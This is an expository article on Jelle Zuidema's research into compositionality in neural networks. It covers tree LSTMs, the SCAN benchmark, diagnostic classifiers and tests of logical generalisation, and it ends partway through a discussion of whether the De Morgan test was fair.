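# Jelle Zuidema on compositionality and generalisation in neural networks

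## What compositionality means and why neural networks were doubted

Compositionality is the principle that the meanings of an expression's parts, and the way the parts combine, determine the meaning of the whole. It explains why people easily understand sentences they have never met before. Neural networks, the programs behind today's language technology, learn from examples by adjusting large sets of numbers, and nobody writes rules of combination into them. Willem (Jelle) Zuidema has repeatedly studied whether they learn such rules anyway. According to the University of Amsterdam's page *Dr. W.H. (Jelle) Zuidema*, he is at its Institute for Logic, Language and Computation, and his work covers music and birdsong as well as language. In 2014 he co-wrote a chapter on what a network would need in order to generalise as people do. In 2015 he and Phong Le built networks that follow the grammatical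 structure of a sentence. From 2016 to 2018 he and several colleagues tested whether networks learn general rules. In 2019 he and Mathijs Mul trained networks on first-order logic without giving them any grammatical structure.

### A sentence worked out by hand

The German logician Gottlob Frege hinted at the principle of compositionality, and the American logician Richard Montague (1930–1971) turned it into a procedure. *Vector-space models of words and sentences* (Repplinger, Beinborn and Zuidema, 2018), an introduction for mathematicians, applies Montague's procedure to the sentence "Gottlob loves Yoshua".

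In "Gottlob loves Yoshua", each word has a grammatical category and a meaning. The two names are proper nouns, and their meanings are the individuals *g* and *y*. The verb combines first with a name on its right, then with one on its left. Its meaning is the function λqλp[love(p)(q)], where each λ marks a place to be filled. When "loves" combines with "Yoshua", *y* replaces *q*, which gives λp[love(p)(y)], the property of loving Yoshua. When that phrase combines with "Gottlob", *g* replaces *p*, which gives love(g)(y), which is either true or false. Each grammatical step therefore has a matching step in meaning. If the names are swapped, the same steps give love(y)(g), a different claim made from the same three words. Adding a new verb only requires specifying its category and meaning.

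The drawback of Montague's method is that its formulas leave the meanings of individual words unanalysed. For example, nothing in love(g)(y) shows that loving is more like admiring than like biting. Montague's followers also had to write the grammar and the word entries by hand, which limited the method's use on computers.

### Word vectors and the problem of combining them

A different tradition began with the words. Its slogan comes from the linguist J. R. Firth: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." A program counts how often a word occurs near certain other words and stores the counts as a list of numbers, called a word vector or embedding. Repplinger and colleagues give invented counts for three nouns near the words "animal", "large", "small" and "USB". "Mouse" gets (8, 2, 4, 3), "elephant" (9, 5, 1, 0) and "car" (1, 4, 3, 0). The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures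 how alike the words are, with 1 for vectors that point the same way. It is 0.86 for mouse and elephant, 0.61 for elephant and car, and 0.57 for mouse and car. Real vectors have hundreds of dimensions, and newer methods obtain them by training a small network to predict a word from its neighbours, or the reverse. Such vectors also capture some relations between words. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to that of "queen".

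Sentence vectors can't be made by counting the words around each sentence, as word vectors can, because most long sentences occur once or not at all, even in an enormous collection of text. The vector of a sentence has to be computed from the vectors of its words, and the problem is which function should combine them.

The simplest way to combine word vectors is to add them, z = x + y. Sums ignore order, so "man bites dog" and "dog bites man" get the same vector. Adding weights, as in z = αx + βy, fixes this. However, the vector for "brown" also reflects its use with dogs and houses, and a sum mixes all of that into "brown cow", which should pick out only the things that are both brown and cows. Multiplying the vectors number by number lets "cow" modify "brown", but again ignores order. The tensor product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, keeps the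 order but quickly becomes too large. Two vectors of 200 numbers produce 40,000, and a third word brings the total to eight million.

The alternative is to let a neural network learn the function from data. Two families of network do this, and "old dogs chase cats" shows the difference. A tree-shaped (recursive) network receives the sentence with its parse tree, the diagram of which words belong together. It applies one learned function *f* to pairs of vectors, from the bottom of the tree to the top:

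- p = f(old, dogs)
- q = f(chase, cats)
- sentence = f(p, q)

A sequential (recurrent) network receives no tree. It reads from left to right and after each word updates a single vector, its hidden state *h*, with a learned function *r*:

- h₁ = r(h₀, old)
- h₂ = r(h₁, dogs)
- h₃ = r(h₂, chase)
- h₄ = r(h₃, cats), which stands for the sentence

The simple recurrent network (SRN) recomputes its whole state at every word. The GRU and the LSTM use learned gates to control what stays in memory. In 2015, Le and Zuidema put LSTM gates into a tree-structured model.

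Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, call tree-shaped networks "compositional by design", but the design fixes only the order of combination. The function *f* is still learned, and it may work well on phrases seen in training and badly on others. A sequential network has to learn both the grouping and the function, which makes its successes more informative and its failures harder to diagnose.

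Researchers test either kind by splitting their examples into a training set and a test set. The network adjusts its numbers on the training set and is then tested on the other set, which it has not seen. A good score means little unless one knows how the two sets differ. If both are random draws from the same data, a network can do well by relying on similarities to its training examples. A zero-shot test is stricter because it holds back a whole type of input from training, such as new words or longer sentences.

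### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, and an early answer

In 1988, before any of these models existed, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued against connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind with neural networks. They wrote that both sides accept that minds have states that represent the world, but only the classical side is committed to a "language of thought", in which those states have parts and a syntax, as sentences do.

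Their best-known argument rests on systematicity, meaning that the ability to understand some sentences is tied to the ability to understand certain others. Anyone who understands "Gottlob loves Yoshua" also understands "Yoshua loves Gottlob". If thoughts have parts, this needs no further explanation, because both thoughts use the same parts and the same rule. In a network, the two thoughts may be unrelated patterns of activity, and training could produce one without the other. A network might still be systematic, but its design would not explain why.

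So the dispute is about explanation as much as performance, and a high test score does not settle it. Hupkes and colleagues argue that any network that handles a sequence outside its training set must have recombined something, so it is more useful to ask whether the parts and rules the network uses are the ones that underlie the language.

Zuidema's early answer to the 1988 challenge is Borensztajn, Zuidema and Bechtel (2014), *Systematicity and the need for encapsulated representations*, a chapter in an MIT Press volume on rethinking that challenge. In computing, a unit is encapsulated if the rest of the system can use it without access to its inner workings, much as Montague's rule can be applied to "Yoshua" without any information about Yoshua. The title presents such units as necessary, which concedes to the critics that a mass of associations is not enough.

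Gideon Borensztajn had addressed a related question in his doctoral thesis, *The neural basis of structure in language* (2011), which Zuidema supervised with Rens Bod. He argued that the SRN fails a criterion of context invariance, and that a systematic model of language needs an architecture with a built-in bias towards structure at least as rich as a context-free grammar, which allows phrases to nest inside phrases. He proposed his own model, the hierarchical prediction network, which forms abstract categories as it learns. Zuidema's later experiments cast some doubt on the need for such a built-in bias, since several of them used standard sequential networks without one.

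### SCAN, the best-known negative result

By 2017 sequential networks dominated machine translation, where nearly every sentence is new, and the old objection looked out of date. Lake and Baroni (2017) tested it under controlled conditions in *Generalization without Systematicity*. Their data set, SCAN, pairs commands in simplified English with sequences of actions. "Jump" becomes JUMP, "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, and "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. A small grammar generates all 20,910 commands. Each command has exactly one correct answer, and an answer counts only if every action is right.

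One recurrent network processed the command and another produced the actions. Lake and Baroni tried 180 variants, including SRNs, GRUs and LSTMs of different sizes, and trained each five times on 100,000 presentations. An LSTM with two layers of 200 units did best overall. The table gives its average score on each test, followed by the score of the variant that did best on that test.

| Test | In training | Held back for the test | Best overall | Best on this test |
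|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 80% of commands | The other 20% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Longer outputs | 16,990 commands of up to 22 actions | 3,920 commands of 24 to 48 actions | 13.8% | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" in new combinations | "Turn left" only by itself | Composed commands with "turn left" | 90.0% | 90.3% |
| "Jump" in new combinations | "Jump" only by itself | Composed commands with "jump" | 0.08% | 1.2% |

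These networks did well on the random split. The overall-best LSTM still got about 93 per cent right after training on only 4 per cent of the commands. Even then, most of the test commands were new combinations of parts it had already seen.

The networks struggled with length, partly because they stopped too early, so Lake and Baroni also tested them with the correct length supplied. This raised the overall-best network's accuracy only to 23.6 per cent, but the best network on this test, a small GRU, rose from 20.8 to 60.2 per cent.

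The "jump" test is the closest to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. The network had been trained on "run twice", "walk twice" and "look twice" and had learned "jump", but it could not do "jump twice". Its hidden states suggest that it did not represent "jump" as similar to the other verbs. After training, the state for "run" was close to the states for "look" and "walk", with cosines of 0.73 and 0.65, while the nearest neighbour of "jump" had a cosine of only 0.15. "Turn left" did not have this problem because its action, LTURN, also occurs in the answers to commands such as "walk left". Even there the network made strange errors, handling "jump right and turn left twice" but failing on "jump right and turn left".

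The test is arguably unfair, because a learner that meets "jump" only in isolation has no evidence that it is the same sort of word as "walk", and no statistical method is guaranteed to succeed on data unlike its training data. Lake and Baroni granted part of this and added some composed "jump" commands to the training set. The network got 4.1 per cent of the remaining ones right with 4 added commands, 15.3 per cent with 8, 70.2 per cent with 16 and 89.9 per cent with 32. It learned quite effectively, but gradually. A learner with the rule "to translate *x* twice, translate *x* and do it again" would need no composed examples of "jump" once it knew what kind of word that was.

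The first follow-up studies supported this verdict, with qualifications. According to Hupkes and colleagues, a second study by the same group used only familiar words in new arrangements and found considerably more systematic behaviour, but still concluded that the networks do not learn compositionally. Convolutional networks, which process short stretches of the input in parallel, later did better than recurrent ones on SCAN, but their errors were not systematic.

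### Several abilities under one name

SCAN's long commands and its "jump" commands test different abilities, and a network could succeed at one and fail at the other. Hupkes, a frequent co-author of Zuidema's, and colleagues including Mul therefore split compositional generalisation into separate tests. Their artificial language consists of instructions for editing strings of letters, such as "Repeat A B C", which yields A B C A B C. They trained an LSTM, a convolutional network and a transformer, the design used in large language models. The LSTM got 79 per cent of the sequences right on an ordinary test set, and the transformer got 92 per cent.

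Systematicity means recombining known parts, so someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat". In the experiment, the networks learned "repeat" and "swap", which exchanges the first and last letters, but never saw "swap" applied directly to "repeat". "Swap repeat A B C" should give C B C A B A. On four withheld pairs of this kind, the LSTM fell to 53 per cent and the transformer to 72. The drop is surprising because the ordinary test had already seemed to require recombination.

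Productivity is the ability to handle longer inputs. Someone who understands "the dog that chased the cat" can also understand "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat". On the productivity test, the LSTM scored 30 per cent and the transformer 50 per cent.

Substitutivity means that replacing a word with a synonym, such as a second word for "repeat", should leave the answer unchanged. When both words occurred equally often and in similar contexts, the transformer's answers were consistent in 98 per cent of cases and the LSTM's in 80 per cent. When one of the two occurred only in very short commands, consistency fell to 90 per cent for the transformer and 60 per cent for the LSTM.

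The remaining tests check whether a network works out a phrase before the expression around it (localism), and whether it applies a rule even where the training data contain an exception (overgeneralisation). Hupkes and colleagues did not tune the three networks for the task, and they present the scores to demonstrate the tests, not to rank architectures.

All these networks were small and trained only on the artificial task. Large language models are first trained on a vast amount of text, and by 2022 they could solve nearly all of SCAN, including the long commands, when prompted to break a command into pieces and translate each in turn. This success does not repeat the original experiment, because "jump" is not a new word for these models. It also does not answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity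 in End-to-End Models*, observe that Fodor and Pylyshyn argued for systematic representations, whereas the benchmarks inspired by their argument mostly measure systematic behaviour. A model can give the right answers for new combinations without having the reusable internal parts that the classical account requires, and only examining its internal states can show whether it has them. Zuidema and his colleagues were already examining hidden states in 2016, using simple classifiers trained to read chosen properties from them.

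## Building sentence meaning along a parse tree: the models with Phong Le

A direct way to build compositionality into a neural network is to give it the parse tree, so that it only has to learn how to combine two vectors into one. Phong Le did this as a doctoral student in Amsterdam, supervised by Rens Bod and Zuidema. In his thesis, *Learning Vector Representations for Sentences* (2016), Le writes that he did all the research and programming himself and that Zuidema helped shape the key ideas. Le chose trees partly because of the binding problem, an old objection to neural networks. A network that reads "fat mice and small cats" has to connect "fat" with "mice" and not with "cats". A parse tree avoids this problem by grouping the words in advance.

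### The plain tree network and its two faults

At each branching point of the tree, or node, the plain network computes a vector *p* for the phrase from the vectors *x* and *y* of its two parts:

p = g(W₁x + W₂y + b)

W₁ and W₂ are matrices of learned weights for the left and right part, and *b* is a list of learned constants. The function *g*, for example tanh, maps each number into a fixed range. This formula replaces the function *f* in the earlier example, "old dogs chase cats". Word order matters because W₁ and W₂ differ. But the same two matrices are used to combine an adjective with its noun and a verb with its object, whereas in Montague's procedure each word has its own way of combining.

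In training, the network makes a prediction about the sentence at the root, the top node of the tree. The prediction error is then passed back down to determine how each weight should change. At every node this signal is multiplied by weights and by the slope of *g*. If the product is usually below one, the signal shrinks exponentially on its way down, so words deep in the tree hardly affect what the network learns (the vanishing gradient problem). The other fault is that each node on the way up mixes a phrase with its neighbour and squeezes the result, so what a low word contributed may be obscured before it reaches the root.

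### A second vector for the context

In the plain network information flows only upwards, so the vector for "old dogs" contains nothing about the rest of the sentence. Le and Zuidema (2014), in *The Inside-Outside Recursive Neural Network model for Dependency Parsing*, gave each node two vectors. The inner vector represents the phrase's content, and the network computes it from the bottom up, as before. The outer vector represents the context, and the network computes it from the top down. For "old dogs", it combines the outer vector of the whole sentence with the inner vector of "chase cats":

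o(old dogs) = g(V₁ o(sentence) + V₂ i(chase cats) + c)

V₁, V₂ and *c* are again learned. The outer vector makes it possible to predict what should fill a position from everything around it.

Le and Zuidema used this for dependency parsing, which links each word to the word it depends on, such as "old" to "dogs". Their model generates a tree from the top and gives each new word a probability. Older models estimated these probabilities by counting, and had to ignore most of the context because long contexts rarely recur. Even in a counting model that looked at only a few neighbouring words in the tree, more than half of the most detailed combinations of word and context had occurred fewer than three times in training. The inside-outside network could use the word's ancestors in the tree, the ancestors' siblings, and the word's own siblings generated so far. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction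 error, was 236.58, against 1,736.73 for the counting model.

An existing program, MSTParser, proposed several trees for each sentence, and the network's probabilities helped choose among them. This raised the share of words attached to the right word from 91.99 to 93.08 per cent, while the counting model raised it to 92.62. The network also raised the share of sentences with every attachment right from 42.80 to 49.17 per cent. TurboParser, one of the best parsers of the time, attached almost the same share of words correctly, 93.05 per cent, but did better when the grammatical labels also had to be correct.

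The context vectors carried useful grammatical information. The experiment provides less evidence about composing meanings, because in this version the content vector of a phrase was that of its main word, so "old dogs" would have had the same content vector as "dogs".

Le and Zuidema (2015) also used the same network to learn parsing without hand-made trees. In *Unsupervised Dependency Parsing*, they started with rough trees from an unsupervised parser and trained both a standard parser and the inside-outside network on them. The parser then produced ten trees per sentence, the network selected one, and the selected trees became the next training set. After repeated rounds, accuracy was 1.8 percentage points above the previous best of 64.4 per cent.

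### A memory cell at every node

Le and Zuidema (2015), in *Compositional Distributional Semantics with Long Short Term Memory*, tackled the two faults of the plain network by borrowing the LSTM from sequential networks. Each node of their tree LSTM has an output vector and a separate memory cell, *c*. For a parent with children *x* and *y*, the computation has four steps:

1. It computes an input gate for each child, i₁ and i₂, from the outputs and memories of both children. A gate is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and the input gate controls how much of the child's output enters the new memory.
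2. It computes a forget gate for each child, f₁ and f₂, in the same way. This gate controls how much of the child's own memory survives.
3. It adds everything up to form the parent's memory, where ⊙ means multiplying number by number: c = f₁⊙cₓ + f₂⊙c_y + g(W₁x⊙i₁ + W₂y⊙i₂ + b).
4. It computes an output gate *o* from the children's outputs and the new memory, which gives the parent's output: p = o⊙g(c).

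Single words start with an empty memory, so a word first enters memory at the node above it. Each child has its own gates, so the network can treat the two differently. For example, if a sentence has a main and a subordinate clause, low gates on the subordinate clause would mean that mostly information from the main clause passes up the tree. With a high input gate and a low forget gate, the network would use a child's current output but drop its older memory.

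The sum in step 3 protects information from deep in the tree, because the old memory is only multiplied by the forget gate and does not pass through *g* on its way into the new one. With invented numbers, a memory of 0.8 that meets a forget gate of 0.9 at each of four levels becomes 0.8 × 0.9⁴, or 0.52, and a training signal that travels down the same path keeps 66 per cent of its strength. A signal cut to a quarter at each level would fall to 0.4 per cent. A quarter is realistic because it is the steepest slope of the sigmoid, one of the functions Le and Zuidema tried for *g*.

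The model needs about 8.5 times as much computation as a plain network with vectors of the same size. The extra computation hardly mattered at the time, because training took about ten minutes on a single processor core.

### The sentiment test

Le and Zuidema tested the tree LSTM on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains 11,855 sentences from film reviews with their parse trees. The main task is to sort sentences into five classes, from very negative to very positive, with 8,544 sentences for training, 1,101 for tuning and 2,210 for testing. An easier version leaves out the neutral sentences and has only two classes, positive and negative.

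The fairest evidence for the gates comes from runs where the plain network and the tree LSTM had the same 100-dimensional GloVe vectors and 50 units per node. Le and Zuidema trained each version ten times. The tree LSTM did better with two of the three functions they tried for *g*, and only slightly better, if at all, with the third, the sigmoid. Its highest median scores were 48.1 per cent on five classes and 86.4 per cent on two. The plain network's results appear only in a graph, but Le and Zuidema note that they were below the 46.1 and 85.3 per cent that İrsoy and Cardie (2014), in *Deep Recursive Neural Networks for Compositionality in Language*, had obtained with a plain network of the same size. The gain was therefore probably at least two percentage points on five classes and one point on two classes. Some of it may come from the many extra weights that the gates add.

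Le and Zuidema compared the run that did best on the tuning sentences with other models. The deep recursive network in the table is İrsoy and Cardie's main model, which stacks several tree networks.

| Model | Uses a parse tree | Five classes | Two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of word pairs | No | 41.9% | 83.1% |
| Convolutional network | No | 48.0% | 88.1% |
| Dynamic convolutional network | No | 48.5% | 86.8% |
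| Paragraph vectors | No | 48.7% | 87.8% |
| Plain tree network, 340 units | Yes | 48.1% | 86.4% |
| Deep recursive network | Yes | 49.8% | 86.6% |
| Tree LSTM, 100-dimensional word vectors | Yes | 48.0% | 86.2% |
| Tree LSTM, 300-dimensional word vectors | Yes | 49.9% | 88.0% |

With the smaller word vectors, the tree LSTM scored lower than several other models, including some that used no tree. Le and Zuidema then switched to 300-dimensional GloVe vectors, computed from 840 billion words instead of 6 billion. With these, the tree LSTM did about as well as the convolutional network on two classes. On five classes, it did about as well as the deep recursive network, with a difference of 0.1 points, or about two test sentences.

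The gated design doesn't explain this last improvement, because the gates were the same before and after. Le and Zuidema don't report results for a plain tree network with the larger vectors. The closest comparison is İrsoy and Cardie's plain network with 340 units, which also used 300-dimensional vectors. The tree LSTM beat it by 1.8 points on five classes and 1.6 on two, but the networks also differed in size, training method and the source of their word vectors. The gates may well explain part of that lead, but these figures don't show how much.

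Two other teams independently built very similar models at the same time. The network by Xiaodan Zhu, Parinaz Sobhani and Hongyu Guo scored 50.1 per cent on five classes. The model in *Improved Semantic Representations From Tree-Structured Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (Tai, Socher and Manning, 2015) scored 51.0 per cent on five classes and 88.0 on two. It has one input gate for all children instead of one for each. Lê left explaining why it did better on five classes to future work.

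Tai and colleagues also ran two comparisons that are missing from the Amsterdam paper. In the first, their tree LSTM scored 43.9 per cent on five classes when its word vectors started out random, 49.7 with fixed GloVe vectors, and 51.0 when training could adjust those vectors. Good word vectors thus added about seven points, far more than the differences between the tree networks in the table. In the second, they trained sequential LSTMs with about the same number of weights. An ordinary one scored 46.4 per cent, and one that read the sentence in both directions scored 49.1. The tree LSTM beat the better sequential network by about two points on five classes and by only half a point on two. Given these results, Le had reason to ask "Do we need trees?", the title of a section in his thesis.

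### Several parses at once

Parsers make mistakes, and some sentences can't be parsed correctly without knowing what they mean. In "ate pho with Milos", the last two words belong with "ate" if Milos is a friend and with "pho" if Milos is a sauce. In *The Forest Convolutional Network*, Le and Zuidema (2015) therefore gave their network a parse forest, a compact set of the more likely parses.

Where the parses build the same phrase in different ways, the network computes a vector for each way and keeps the largest number in each position, so the result can combine features of several parses. The network also doesn't need binary trees. It slides a small window along the parts of a phrase, however many there are, to produce several candidate vectors, and again keeps the largest number in each position.

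The Forest Convolutional Network scored 51.0 per cent on five sentiment classes and 89.1 on two, matching Tai and colleagues on the five-class task and beating them by 1.1 points on the two-class task. Le and Zuidema also traced which parts of a sentence supplied the numbers that reached the root. In "Most of the action setups are incoherent", the words "most" and "incoherent" contributed heavily, and grammatical phrases contributed more than ill-formed ones like "of the action". Oddly, the full stop also contributed heavily. Le and Zuidema guessed that the network used it to store neutral features, but did not test this.

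The second task was to sort 500 questions by the type of answer they call for. The new network got 94.8 per cent right, the tree LSTM 93.4, and a system with 60 hand-written rules 95.0. Le and Zuidema suggest that the tree LSTM did poorly because the questions are short and their trees shallow, so its memory was of little help.

### Measuring the vanishing gradient

The sentiment scores are weak evidence that memory cells help for the reason Le and Zuidema gave. The treebank labels the sentiment of every phrase and sentence, so training signals enter at all levels of the tree, which may ease the vanishing gradient problem, as İrsoy and Cardie point out. In *Quantifying the vanishing gradient and long distance dependency problem*, Le and Zuidema (2016) designed an artificial task in which only the root has a label.

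A "sentence" in this task is a string of whole numbers up to 10,000, with a randomly generated binary tree. Exactly one number, the keyword, is below 1,000, and its hundreds digit is the answer, so if the keyword is 607, the answer is 6. Random guessing is right 10 per cent of the time. Both networks trained on 10,000 examples for each of ten ranges of sentence length.

The plain network did reasonably well on sentences of up to 10 numbers and was close to guessing on longer ones. The tree LSTM stayed above 90 per cent accuracy up to 30 numbers and clearly beat guessing up to 70, after which it was no better than the plain network. To separate depth from length, Le and Zuidema used only sentences of 21 to 30 numbers and varied how far the keyword was from the root. The plain network was very accurate down to a depth of 3 and then fell quickly towards chance, while the tree LSTM stayed above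 90 per cent until the depth reached 8.

They also measured the training signal, dividing its strength at the keyword by its strength at the root. In the plain network, this ratio fell with depth, as expected. In the tree LSTM, it rose sharply early in training, sometimes too far, then settled without vanishing, even at depths of 12 and 13. However, at depth 10 the plain network's ratio recovered after enough training while its accuracy remained at chance, so a strong training signal is evidently not enough if the keyword's information still gets lost on the way up to the root.

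How much this matters for real text is less certain. In the sentiment treebank, more than three quarters of the words are at depths of less than 10. At those depths in the artificial task, the tree LSTM still works fairly well, but the plain network has often failed. The artificial task is also harder than judging the sentiment of a film review, because the answer depends on one item and everything else is noise.

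### Supplied trees and familiar combinations

Outside parsers supplied the trees or forests for the sentiment experiments, and a random generator supplied those for the artificial task, so the networks never had to discover which words belong together, such as "old" with "dogs". Discovering these groupings is half of what compositionality requires. The unsupervised parser learned groupings without hand-made trees, but Le and Zuidema did not use it to compute sentence meanings.

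Unlike Lake and Baroni's later test with "jump", none of these tests withheld a type of combination from training. A comparable sentiment test would train a network on "not" with many adjectives and on "boring" without "not", then test it on "not boring". The treebank's test sentences are new, but the split doesn't ensure that they require a kind of combination absent from training. Sentiment is also a crude measure of meaning, because "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" are equally neutral. The 2016 task involved only finding a keyword, with nothing to combine, and Le and Zuidema left negation and other cases of real composition for later work.

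## General rules or local patterns: the tests of 2016 to 2018

Arithmetic tests composition more directly than film reviews do, because the value of (5 − (2 + 3)) depends only on the numbers, signs and brackets, with no idioms or ambiguous words. In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, which extends a 2016 workshop paper, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) trained small networks to work out such sums.

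Their language contains the whole numbers from −10 to 10, plus, minus and brackets, and the networks treat each of these as a word. The training set had 3,000 expressions of each of five lengths, namely one, two, four, five and seven numbers. The test expressions had up to nine numbers, so lengths three, six, eight and nine were new.

The plain tree network, which receives the grouping in advance, learned to judge which of two expressions had the higher value, or whether they were equal. Six of the eight trained networks got 98 to 99 per cent right, and the other two performed at chance. The networks' vectors had only two dimensions, so each node's computation could be drawn. The weights send the left and right numbers to two nearly perpendicular lines, the sign pushes the sum towards one of two axes, and the function *g* squeezes the result back into range. The next node can do the same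 with that result, so in principle the step can repeat indefinitely.

The sequential networks had to work out the grouping from the brackets. With brackets included, an expression with nine numbers is 33 words long. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema trained 20 SRNs and 20 GRUs, each with 15 hidden units, to output the value of each expression. Three SRNs learned nothing about the structure, and it is unclear how much the other 17 learned. Most GRUs did well, and their error grew only slowly as expressions got longer, even at lengths they had not seen in training.

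### Reading a strategy from the hidden states

A GRU could solve these sums in at least two ways. A cumulative solver keeps a running total and updates it at every number. A recursive solver sets the total aside when a bracket opens, works out the part inside, and then combines the two. For (5 + (2 − 3)), they hold different values along the way:

| Read so far | Cumulative solver | Recursive solver |
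|---|---|---|
| (5 | 5 | 5 |
| (5 + (2 | 7 | 2, with 5 set aside |
| (5 + (2 − 3 | 4 | −1, with 5 set aside |
| (5 + (2 − 3)) | 4 | 4 |

A minus before a bracket makes the cumulative strategy harder. In (5 − (2 − 3)), the solver has to add the 3. It must therefore remember whether it is adding or subtracting, and restore the earlier setting when a bracket closes, but it never has to store a subtotal.

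To find out which strategy the best GRU had learned, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema used what they called diagnostic classifiers. They recorded the GRU's hidden state after every word and worked out which value each kind of solver would hold at that point. They trained a separate linear model to predict these values from the hidden states, leaving the GRU unchanged. A linear model is too simple to do the sums, so if it predicts the values well, the hidden states must already contain them in an accessible form.

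On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the true values for the cumulative strategy and at 0.52 for the recursive one. Another classifier predicted whether the solver should be adding or subtracting, with 98 to 100 per cent accuracy for expressions of up to five numbers and 93 per cent for nine.

The match was imperfect. The predicted total drifted a little at every word, whereas a cumulative solver's total changes only at a number. The classifiers also did badly on expressions whose brackets all close at the end, such as (1 − (2 − (3 − 4))). A cumulative solver should do well on these, because they never require it to restore an earlier setting.

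The cumulative strategy is a general rule, since it gives the right answer at any length. But it isn't compositional in the usual sense, because the solver never works out the value of (2 − 3). It succeeds here because one can always remove the brackets from such a sum by changing signs. The GRU's results therefore suggest that a network can generalise to longer inputs without computing the meanings of the phrases inside them.

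### Seven relations and 800 sentences

Zuidema's next case was a logical task from Bowman, Potts and Manning (2014), in *Recursive Neural Networks Can Learn Logical Semantics*. They trained tree networks to identify the logical relation between two sentences, using seven relations between sets:

| Relation | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forward entailment | The first set lies inside the second, which is larger | turtle, reptile |
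| Reverse entailment | The second set lies inside the first, which is larger | reptile, turtle |
| Equivalence | The sets are the same | couch, sofa |
| Alternation | The sets don't overlap, and some things are in neither | turtle, warthog |
| Negation | The sets don't overlap, and everything is in one of them | able, unable |
| Cover | The sets overlap, and everything is in at least one of them | animal, non-turtle |
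| Independence | Any other case | turtle, pet |

For sentences, each set contains the situations in which the sentence is true. The relation from "all reptiles walk" to "some turtles move" is forward entailment, because turtles are reptiles, walking is a way of moving, and the logic assumes that turtles exist.

Each sentence consists of a quantifier, a noun and a verb. The ten quantifiers are "some", "most", "all", "two", "three" and their negations, such as "no" and "not all". There are five nouns and four verbs, and "not" can precede any of them, which gives 10 × 10 × 8 = 800 sentences. A plain tree network computes a vector of 25 numbers for each sentence in a pair, another layer compares the two vectors, and a classifier picks one of the seven relations. Bowman and colleagues trained the network on about 27,000 pairs and tested it on about 7,000. It got 99.2 per cent of the test pairs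 right, and they concluded that it had learned the underlying logic almost perfectly.

### Why a random split was not enough

Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Can Neural Networks Learn Logical Reasoning?*, replicated this result, with accuracy of 98.9 to 99.5 per cent on held-out pairs. They then asked whether the network had found a global solution, based on what each quantifier means, that would work for any pair of sentences. The alternative was a local solution, a collection of separate patterns that are each reliable only for cases close to the training examples.

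A random split can't distinguish general rules from local patterns. If the test set contains the pair "all turtles walk" and "some reptiles move", the training set probably contains "all warthogs walk" and "some mammals move", or another pair with the same quantifiers and the same relation. A network that treats "all … some …" as a single pattern, and has learned which nouns and verbs include which, will get the test pair right without any general understanding of "all". Ten quantifiers make only 100 ordered combinations, so 27,000 training pairs provide an average of 270 examples of each. Bowman and colleagues describe a split in which no test sentence occurs in training, but the training set can still contain near-copies with a different noun or verb.

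Their baseline also suggests the test was easy. A network that only added up the word vectors scored 93.9 per cent, although it can't distinguish "some non-turtles walk" from "some turtles don't walk".

Veldhoen and Zuidema also plotted the vectors of all 800 sentences, reducing the 25 dimensions to two. The sentences clustered mainly by quantifier, and those with "two" and "three" largely overlapped. In some clusters, negating the verb moved a sentence by a constant amount, and in others it produced a mirror image. The network had therefore learned regular patterns for negation, but they differed between quantifiers.

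They then plotted the difference between the two vectors in each of 6,818 pairs. The pairs for each relation were spread over several clusters, which the researchers suspected were separate reasoning patterns. If the network represented entailment in a single way, one might expect all the entailing pairs to show a similar difference. This evidence is only suggestive, because a two-dimensional plot can hide structure in 25 dimensions, and the network's comparison layer could still bring the clusters together.

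### De Morgan's laws as a stricter test

A stricter test needs pairs with no close relatives in the training set. Veldhoen and Zuidema found some in De Morgan's laws for quantifiers, which state four equivalences for any noun N and verb V:

- "all N V" and "no N not V"
- "all N not V" and "no N V"
- "not all N V" and "some N not V"
- "not all N not V" and "some N V"

These pairs were missing from the data because of how Bowman and colleagues had labelled it. They used a calculus by Bill MacCartney and Christopher Manning that turns the first sentence into the second one edit at a time, finds the relation at each step, and joins the results. Between "all hippos bark" and "no hippos not bark", it goes as follows:

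1. "All hippos bark" becomes "no hippos bark". The two can't both be true, but both are false if only some hippos bark, so the relation is alternation.
2. "No hippos bark" becomes "no hippos not bark", which means that no hippo fails to bark. The relation is alternation again, for the same reason.
3. The calculus joins the two alternations. It now has only the information that the first and last sentences both exclude the middle one, which leaves five of the seven relations possible, including equivalence, entailment in either direction and independence.

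In the same way, someone who knows only that turtles aren't warthogs and that warthogs aren't reptiles can't work out how turtles and reptiles are related. Using "all hippos not bark" as the intermediate step instead also produces two alternations. The data set included only pairs for which the calculus gave a single answer, so its only equivalent pairs were identical sentences.

Veldhoen and Zuidema generated all 160 pairs that fit the four laws and gave them to the trained networks. The networks did not answer "equivalent" more often than chance, nor did they choose entailment in either direction. In the plots, equivalent sentences were not close together. Each law had its own shift from one sentence to the other, and this shift stayed much the same when the noun or verb changed.

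Veldhoen and Zuidema concluded that the networks generalised over nouns and verbs but had learned the relations between quantifiers case by case. They doubted, for instance, that the networks had grasped the monotonicity of "all", meaning how it responds to broader and narrower terms. "All" is downward monotone in its first argument, so "all reptiles walk" entails "all turtles walk", with a narrower noun. It is upward monotone in its second argument, so "all reptiles walk" also entails "all reptiles move", with a broader verb. (The paper's conclusion swaps the two directions, but this slip doesn't affect the experiment.)

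### Was the test fair?

In *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) objected that the De Morgan test was unfair. If training gives no basis for the right answer, a wrong answer may reflect the data rather than the network.

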